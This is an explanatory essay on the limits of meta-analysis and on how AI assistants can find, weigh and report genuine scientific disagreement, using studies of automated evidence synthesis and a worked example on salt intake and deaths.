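I² depends on how precise the studies are as well as on how much their effects vary, though people often read it as the amount of variation. If the large, conflicting studies had been ten times larger and found the same effects, I² would rise from 87 to 99 per cent, but the prediction interval would hardly change. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity*, a guide to common errors in meta-analysis, compares the problem to describing a class's test scores. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, most students score between 40 and 60. If the standard deviation is 20, most score between 10 and 90. The prediction interval gives the same kind of range for effects.

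The pooled effect of 0.25 doesn't describe any of the ten conflicting studies. If the first five used a high dose of a drug and the others a low one, it would be sensible to report a benefit of about 0.5 at the high dose and none at the low dose. Within each group of five, the results differ no more than chance would explain. But a plausible explanation is easy to find after the fact. The two groups might also differ in country, decade or laboratory, and ten studies are too few to tell which difference matters. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, note that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of such variation reliably. They also caution that random-effects models assume the true effects follow a normal distribution, with most of them near the middle. In this example, the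 true effects fall into two clusters with nothing between them, so the prediction interval is only a rough guide.

### What pooling cannot repair

The most serious weakness of meta-analysis is publication bias, because reviewers cannot weigh studies they cannot find. Suppose again that each study has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, but that journals publish only the significant results. The published estimates would average about 1.8 times the true effect, because only studies that overestimated it by luck would reach significance. Pooling a hundred of them would give a narrow confidence interval around this inflated estimate.

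Reviewers look for signs of this by comparing small studies with large ones. A small study needs a large estimate to reach significance, so if non-significant results are missing, the published small studies will tend to report larger effects. Egger's test checks for this pattern but cannot establish its cause, since small trials may also recruit sicker patients or deliver the treatment more carefully. A better remedy is to find the missing studies, as the researchers who pooled the hydroxychloroquine trials did.

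Precise studies can also be biased. A study of 100,000 medical records can have a tiny standard error and still be wrong because healthier people chose the treatment, and weighting by precision would give it far more influence than a careful trial of 1,000 patients. Reviewers therefore have to assess each study's risk of bias separately from its precision. They also have to decide which studies qualify and which outcomes to use. Deeks and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds.

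A meta-analysis estimates an effect from the available studies. Even a flawless one would not measure scientific consensus, because experts may have good reasons to distrust those studies or to draw on other kinds of evidence. But it gives an assistant a defensible summary of the evidence, which is usually what users want when they ask whether a treatment works.

### How well software does it

The obstacle to weighing evidence is labour, since a systematic review can take more than a thousand hours. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that carries out the whole process. It writes a search plan, finds and screens papers, extracts their statistics, pools them and checks for publication bias.

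AutoSynthesis was tested on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people, and its result was compared with a 2025 meta-analysis by human researchers. The system found 28 candidate papers, judged 19 eligible and got usable numbers from eight. Five of these were among the seven studies in the human analysis. Of the two it lacked, its search missed one and it could not download the full text of the other. Of its three extra studies, one had come out after the human search ended and another was a preprint on a site that the human team had not searched. The third was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

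| | AutoSynthesis | Human meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 8 | 7 |
| Effect estimates | 20 | 11 |
| Pooled effect (Hedges' g) | 0.143 | 0.020 |
| I² | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| Egger's test for small-study effects | p = 0.006 | p = 0.018 |

Hedges' g measures the difference in units of standard deviation. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two pooled effects as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers had used for reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for this question, because a result of −0.17, which would mean that people are more persuasive than models, would also have counted as similar. In the automated report, models have a small but statistically significant advantage (95 per cent confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the human estimate is practically zero.

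The wide variation between studies matters more than either average. If the 20 estimates were about equally precise, the published figures would imply a prediction interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.53, so models would be more persuasive in some settings and less in others. The 20 estimates came from only eight studies, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent estimates would.

Xie and colleagues tested more systems on far more questions, but did not ask the systems to calculate effects. They collected 422 meta-analyses from *Nature* Portfolio journals and used 86 for the test. For each of the 86, a system received the research question and had to find the relevant studies among 140,585 articles, choose which to include and write a conclusion.

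Finding the articles was easier than choosing which ones to include. The top 200 results from the best search method contained 91.7 per cent of the articles that the human reviewers had included, along with about 183 others per question. When GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each wrote a report from those 200 abstracts, they listed only 48 to 51 per cent of the articles that should have been included. Two research agents that searched repeatedly listed 27 and 30 per cent, although about three-quarters of the articles they listed were correct.

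Better searching would not have solved this. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct articles, it still listed just 48 per cent of them, and in eight of the 86 reports it listed none. This may be because the models wrote something like an ordinary summary with a dozen references, when the task called for a complete list of the evidence. A system that screened each abstract separately did no better, rejecting about half of the correct articles it had found.

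The systems' conclusions were also unreliable. Xie and colleagues classed each published conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems matched it in 51 to 62 per cent of cases. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common answer would do better. With only 86 questions, differences of a few points between systems could easily be chance. The "mixed" label covers both studies that conflict and studies that consistently find no effect, so the test cannot show whether a system can tell these apart.

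The test puts the systems at a disadvantage in some ways. They worked mainly from abstracts, and the answer key contained only the included articles that Xie and colleagues could match in PubMed, so some choices marked wrong may have been right. More capable models have come out since.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that do research, King (2026) warns that they could "automate error". Those errors would be correlated, because a thousand meta-analyses from one system could all omit the same kinds of study. AutoSynthesis records why it included or excluded each paper, so a reviewer can look for the missing ones. Taherinezhad and colleagues do not regard the system as a replacement for expert reviewers.

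## How an AI assistant can find and report genuine disagreement

Statistics such as I² can show that studies conflict, but not why. Two papers may reach opposite conclusions because experts are divided, because the papers describe different patients, or because one is out of date. An assistant has to tell these situations apart because each needs a different answer.

### Four cases that look alike

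Genuine disagreement is the conflict that remains after a reader has accounted for differences in question, population, method and date. One example is the question of whether a virus like one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in women. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven specialists appraised 24 studies of this question, with three reading each paper. They reached directly opposite conclusions about the same paper on only four of 336 multiple-choice items, so the conflict lies mostly between the studies rather than in how experts read them.

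Some studies seem to disagree because they answered different questions. Meteorologists use the term "Spanish plume" both for a stream of hot, dry air and for the wider weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A statement can be true of the air stream and false of the weather pattern, so two authors who seem to contradict each other may both be right. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on a published review of 102 articles that had documented this confusion. Physicists' long argument over high-temperature superconductors is partly of this kind, since Cheng and colleagues found that support for the rival mechanisms differs between families of materials.

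In other cases, later work has overturned an old result. Physicists once reported that the nucleus niobium-86 has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56 seconds, but later work showed that the state does not exist. Both reports are still in the literature, though physicists do not disagree about the state.

Finally, a question can be controversial in public but not among experts. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 88 per cent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that genetically modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of US adults. The association's members come from every field, so a better guide to expert opinion is the 2016 report of a US National Academies committee, which found no substantiated evidence that these foods were less safe than others.

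Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, drew up a similar classification for web searches. Annotators read the search results for 458 questions and sorted them into five types, each with a recommended response:

| Type | Questions | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
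| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the recent sources |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate sources |

Models often gave accurate answers in the wrong style for the type of conflict, and they improved substantially when the prompt asked them to reason about the type first. But the third type includes both questions of taste, such as whether people are fundamentally good, and contradictory research findings. A neutral summary suits questions of taste but can mislead readers about research findings if the evidence strongly favors one side. The classification also has no category for public controversies that experts regard as settled.

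### A procedure, applied to salt

Researchers have argued for decades about whether eating less salt prevents deaths. An assistant could sort their conflicting papers in seven steps.

1. State the claim exactly. "Cutting salt reduces deaths" could refer to healthy people, people with high blood pressure or people with heart failure. It could mean eating less salt, or switching to a substitute in which potassium chloride replaces some of the sodium chloride. A trial that measures only blood pressure doesn't test any version of the claim directly.

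2. Search for both sides. The assistant should also search for papers reporting that salt reduction does nothing or does harm. The opposite claim needs careful wording. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, used a language model to write opposites. It turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both statements could be true.

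3. Extract findings from the full text. For each study, the assistant should record the participants, the comparison, the outcome and the size of the effect, with a quotation and page number that someone can check. In 2014 Adler and colleagues pooled eight trials for Cochrane, most of them testing advice to eat less salt. At the longest follow-up, the risk of death in the low-salt groups was 0.90 times that of the others among people with normal blood pressure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.40) and 0.99 times among people with high blood pressure (0.87 to 1.14). "No significant effect" would be a poor summary, because these intervals include both a worthwhile benefit and some harm.

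4. Match population and method. In 2021 Neal and colleagues reported a trial in 600 Chinese villages with 20,995 people, most of whom had survived a stroke. Half of the villages received a salt substitute containing 25 per cent potassium chloride. Over nearly five years, the death rate in those villages was 12 per cent lower (5 to 18). This doesn't contradict the Cochrane result. The villagers were at higher risk, many more of them died, which made an effect easier to detect, and the extra potassium lowers blood pressure by itself.

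5. Trace repeated statements to their primary data. A 2024 meta-analysis by Greenwood and colleagues also reported 12 per cent fewer deaths with salt substitutes, but about three-quarters of the participants in that calculation came from Neal's trial. The two results are therefore not independent. Tracing also catches errors that spread by repetition. One AI-written summary in Al Kalbani's test described the Spanish plume as warm, moist air, as several of the 102 articles do, although the 1968 paper that first described it has warm, dry air above a moist layer.

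6. Check for retractions. In 2013 the journal *Heart* retracted a meta-analysis that had found roughly twice as many deaths among heart failure patients on low-salt diets. Some of the underlying papers contained duplicate data, and the original records were no longer available. SODIUM-HF, a later trial with 806 heart failure patients, found no clear effect on deaths.

7. Look for expert assessments. The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, which contains about 2 grams of sodium. In 2013 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to say whether going below 2.3 grams of sodium improved health. Its successor in 2019 advised adults who eat more than that to cut down.

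These steps leave a narrower dispute about people who eat fairly little salt. In 2014 Martin O'Donnell and colleagues followed about 100,000 people and found the lowest risk of death and cardiovascular disease among those who consumed between 3 and 6 grams of sodium a day. They estimated each person's intake from a single morning urine sample, which critics consider unreliable. Illness can also make people eat less, which could make low intake look harmful. In 2016 Nancy Cook and colleagues averaged several 24-hour urine collections per person and found that deaths rose with sodium intake and did not increase at the low end, although few of their participants ate very little salt. The difference in measurement probably explains part of the conflict. But each side knows the other's arguments and is still unpersuaded, so the rest is genuine disagreement.

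### How well models do the parts

An assistant can only weigh the papers it finds. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the 102 articles in the Spanish plume review. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. When two of the tools searched again through a university library login, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79. An assistant without such access could miss one side of a debate because its papers are behind a paywall.

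Models screen papers well when they have clear criteria. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models which papers were relevant to three topics in materials science. The best model scored 96 to 98 per cent, averaging the share of relevant papers it kept and the share of irrelevant ones it rejected. The systems in the meta-analysis test by Xie and colleagues did much worse, but eligibility for a meta-analysis is harder to judge than relevance to a topic.

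Searching for the opposite claim helps only a little. In Biswas and Uzuner's test on biomedical claims, adding results for the opposite claim to a PubMed search raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Combining PubMed, Wikipedia and Google usually helped with biomedical claims but made the models worse at judging political ones. Biswas and Uzuner also show users how confident the model is with each source separately. Users can take a large gap as a warning that the sources differ, but they can't tell from it whether experts disagree.

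#### Reading and extracting

Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles. Every tool recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance, but the tools also classed between 40 and 79 per cent of the other 84 as substantive, though these mention it only in passing. An assistant that makes this mistake will treat authors who repeat a claim as if they had investigated it.

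Extracting particular facts went better. Every quotation from two of the tools appeared word for word in the cited article, while the third tool altered 7 of its 101 quotations. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracted trial results with 91.7 per cent accuracy. When its independent agents disagreed about a value, the system sent that value to a person. Accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent after people had reviewed 15.6 per cent of the values. Here, disagreement between models was useful because it showed where to look for mistakes.

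#### Deciding what can be compared

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, isolated the decision about which findings are comparable. They gave models a puzzle in which 12 imaginary laboratories had run some of the same experiments, but copying errors had reversed every result in some laboratories' records. The models had to work out which records were reversed. If two laboratories reported the same direction for a shared experiment, both records or neither were reversed, and if they reported opposite directions, exactly one was. One solution fitted 23 of the 24 constraints, while another fitted 22 but agreed better with what biologists would expect.

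When the researchers stated the constraints directly, Claude Opus 5 found the better-fitting solution in 96 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90 per cent. When the same information came as laboratory reports, Claude Opus 5 found it in only 27 per cent and usually chose the biologically expected solution. Its score rose to 92 per cent when the researchers asked it to formalise the problem and told it that two laboratories had performed each experiment independently. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, scoring 65 per cent on the plain reports and 85 per cent with both additions to the prompt.

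The difference is only one constraint, so a biologist might reasonably side with Claude, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that the better-fitting answer is always scientifically better. But a model that relies on expectations may explain away the surprising result that makes a field disagree. An assistant should therefore list the findings it compared and give its reasons for treating them as comparable.

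Simple rules are not enough to find genuine disagreement. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* flags a contradiction when two claims cover a similar topic and report different directions of effect. It reports the conflict to the clinician, which is better than averaging it away. But it again counts "no effect" as opposing, so it would probably flag the Chinese salt trial and the Cochrane review as contradictory, although they are compatible.

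#### Detecting contradictions

Models are poor at finding contradictions inside a whole paper. In the breast cancer study, a human reader had found 13, such as conflicting descriptions of the same experiment. No model found more than one of these when reading the full papers, but three models found 9, 11 and 12 when given only the relevant passages. The researchers blame the length of the papers. However, the models that read full papers also had to answer a 77-item questionnaire, and the short passages showed models where to look, so the test can't show which difference mattered. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human reader had missed, but it misread or invented two.

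Contradictions between documents seem easier to detect. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), a model labelled each claim in an answer as supported or contradicted by each source. This method correctly identified whether the sources conflicted in 93 per cent of 2,293 examples. But more than half of the examples came from collections in which researchers had planted false statements, such as that Joe Biden wrote *Dreams From My Father*, and scientific conflicts are rarely so obvious.

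An assistant may also detect a conflict but not mention it in its answer. Liu and colleagues asked three models 100 questions with conflicting sources, and about half of the claims in the models' answers had sources on both sides. Prompting for more balance reduced this share by less than two percentage points, and the most strongly worded prompt increased it for one model.

Models can also count the same evidence more than once. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test with one claim about cholesterol-lowering statins. GPT-5.5 and Qwen recognised every time that a later paper analysed the same trial as an earlier one. Yet when asked separately to weigh the evidence, GPT-5.5 counted the later paper as independent support in four of five runs, and Qwen did so in all five. The test was small, but it suggests that software should group papers by trial before a model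 weighs them.

#### Reaching a verdict

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, and used the databases' records to label each claim as supported or refuted. On 406 of the molecular biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the label 60.3 per cent of the time when it read one abstract chosen by an expert, and 52.2 per cent of the time when it read five abstracts from a search. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 54.7 per cent, because 222 of the 406 claims were supported.

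The model often called a claim refuted just because it had found no clear support. Ai and colleagues did better with ProClaim, a system that agreed with the labels on 78 per cent of one group of these claims and 80 per cent of the other. It searches repeatedly and keeps a record outside the model's working text. Each entry is one fact, linked to its source and labelled for its stance on the claim. The system uses the record to decide what to search for next, and a small trained model decides when there is enough evidence.

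Each of these features improved agreement with the labels on a sample of 200 claims from all five databases. Given the same papers, a model matched the labels 77 per cent of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70 per cent when it read full texts and 65 per cent when it read abstracts. Agents that kept everything in their working text reached only 60 to 63 per cent. ProClaim's agreement fell from 77 to 65 per cent when it searched for a fixed number of rounds instead of using the trained model.

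The databases measure consensus imperfectly. In one of them, Ai and colleagues counted a claim as supported if at least five papers agreed on the direction of an effect, which is a form of vote counting. ProClaim did much worse on nuclear physics, where it agreed with 52 per cent of the labels and gave no verdict on 36 per cent of the claims.

Cases with weak evidence are the hardest. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched 62 per cent of the reviewers' conclusions. The models did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, because they tended to commit to a definite answer. A prompt explaining how to grade evidence didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 per cent of the time when every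 study pointed to the review's conclusion and 41 per cent when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each study pointed to. Newer models may do better.

An assistant must also handle sources that are false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, generated 5,933 credible-looking documents that argued for false conclusions. Models asked to check these documents identified them as misleading, but research agents that encountered them during a long investigation still adopted some of the conclusions. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

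### Asking the experts

All these tests examine published papers, not what experts believe. The philosopher Peter Vickers has tried to make surveying experts quick enough to do routinely. In June 2023 he and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, asking how far they agreed with one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. Answering took about ten seconds, and 6,807 (34 per cent) replied.

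A survey like this is cheap and easy to repeat, but two-thirds of those invited did not reply. If 95 per cent of respondents agreed, agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 32 to 98 per cent. The true figure would be close to 95 per cent if those who didn't reply held similar views, but people with strong opinions may be more likely to respond. Vickers's survey also covered scientists in general, most of whom don't study viruses. In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he proposes treating a claim as established when at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a fact, so the choice of whom to ask is very important.

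Climate consensus studies illustrate the problem. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82 per cent of 3,146 earth scientists thought human activity was a significant cause of warming. The well-known 97 per cent figure from their survey is based on the answers of 77 climate specialists. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers. About 66 per cent took no position on the cause of warming, 33 per cent endorsed human causation and 0.7 per cent rejected it. Their headline figure of 97 per cent is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position.

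The economist Richard Tol criticised Cook's sample and classification but did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 abstracts explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming. They were right that this is a stronger claim than saying humans contribute to warming. But authors seldom restate what their readers already accept, and scientists surveyed about the stronger claim also broadly agree with it. In a 2021 survey by Krista Myers and colleagues, 91 per cent of 2,780 earth scientists said that warming was mostly due to human activity, as did 98.7 per cent of the 153 whom the researchers had confirmed as climate experts.

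Selecting experts by their publications could exclude dissenters whose papers journals reject, but including everyone would dilute the answer with the views of people who have never studied the question. An assistant should report whom a survey asked and how many replied, along with the percentage who agreed.

Assessment panels take much longer but explain their reasoning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needed 234 authors for its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, which cited more than 14,000 works and received 78,007 review comments. Governments approve the summary line by line, which may encourage cautious wording. A panel's conclusions also depend on its members and can go out of date, as the two US committees on salt show. An assistant that relies on a panel should therefore give the date of its report and look for large studies published since.

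### Rating evidence and agreement

Panels have standard ways to report how sure they are. The IPCC scale applies to findings of every kind. GRADE, used by Cochrane and many guideline bodies, applies mainly to the effects of treatments.

| | IPCC confidence scale | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A finding | The estimated effect of a treatment on one outcome |
| Where the rating starts | Evidence (limited, medium or robust) and agreement (low, medium or high) | High for randomised trials, low for observational studies |
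| How assessors reach the final rating | They combine evidence and agreement by judgement | They lower it for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs of missing studies, and may raise it, for example for a very large effect |
| Levels | Five, from very low to very high confidence | Four, from very low to high certainty |

An assistant using GRADE must give reasons for its rating and rate certainty separately from the size of an effect. A Cochrane review that Polzak and colleagues reproduce found high-certainty evidence that two doses of a cholera vaccine cut cases by 37 per cent after one year, but only moderate-certainty evidence for a 64 per cent reduction after two years. Without a stated reason, a rating of "low" can mean either that there are few studies or that many studies conflict.

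The IPCC scale distinguishes these situations by rating evidence and agreement separately. The old consensus that acid caused stomach ulcers would rate as high agreement with limited evidence, because few doctors had tested the bacterial theory. That rating means one good study could change the consensus. The dispute about low salt intake has a good deal of evidence but low agreement. The scale's weakness is that "agreement" can mean agreement among experts or among findings, and a panel may not say which.

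An assistant can use GRADE to rate the evidence for each outcome, and separately report what surveys or panels have found about expert opinion. If there are no surveys or panels, the assistant should say so.

### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists' wish to be fair, which serves readers well on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact. Well-meant measures of quality could push an assistant towards it. ConflictScore, for example, counts a claim as conflicted if even one source contradicts it. A company that trained its assistant to lower this score could produce one that hedges about vaccine safety because of a single unreliable website.

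Liu and colleagues give an example in which adding a qualification would be better than presenting a debate. In September 2025 they asked the search tool Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of its sources described exceptions such as severe allergies. Perplexity only needed to say who should seek advice first, because these sources did not oppose vaccination.

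Models seem fairly resistant to false balance when users push for it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not retreat from scientific consensus when users expressed doubt. But some models held firm only by accident, and their resistance failed in longer conversations or on other subjects. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models mostly give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates online discussion of them. If so, models will be less reliable on subjects where most online discussion comes from non-experts.

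False certainty seems to be the more common fault. Al Kalbani and colleagues told three tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, yet the output of one still included the phrase "absolute consensus", and an expert reviewer found all three unusually confident in describing where the literature agreed. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both lay people and experts did. These included general statements that leave out whom a finding applies to, which can turn a result about stroke survivors into advice for everyone.

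Several models that share a mistake can also produce false certainty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a system that responds to agreement among a group of models by writing two to four new searches for evidence against their answer, then prompts them to reconsider. Just telling the models that they may be wrong is a poor test, because they tend to abandon correct answers too. Locking the certainty rating before the model drafts its answer would also help, because fluent wording couldn't then raise it.

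A good answer about dissent says how many experts hold the view, what evidence they have and which part of the claim they dispute. On salt, a bare tally of reports for and against would tell a reader very little. This is how an assistant might answer the question "Does cutting salt intake reduce deaths?":

> Whether eating less salt prevents deaths depends on how people cut down and how much they eat now. For people who have had a stroke, or are over 60 with high blood pressure, replacing ordinary salt with a potassium-enriched substitute probably reduces deaths. In a trial of 20,995 such people in rural China, the death rate over five years was 12 per cent lower with the substitute. These substitutes can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. Eating less salt lowers blood pressure, but the trials have been too small to show whether this also prevents deaths. Experts broadly agree that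 people who eat a lot of salt should cut down, but they disagree about going below roughly 7.5 grams a day. Some studies link lower intakes to more deaths, but studies that measured intake more carefully generally do not. The World Health Organization recommends less than 5 grams. People with heart failure should ask their doctor.
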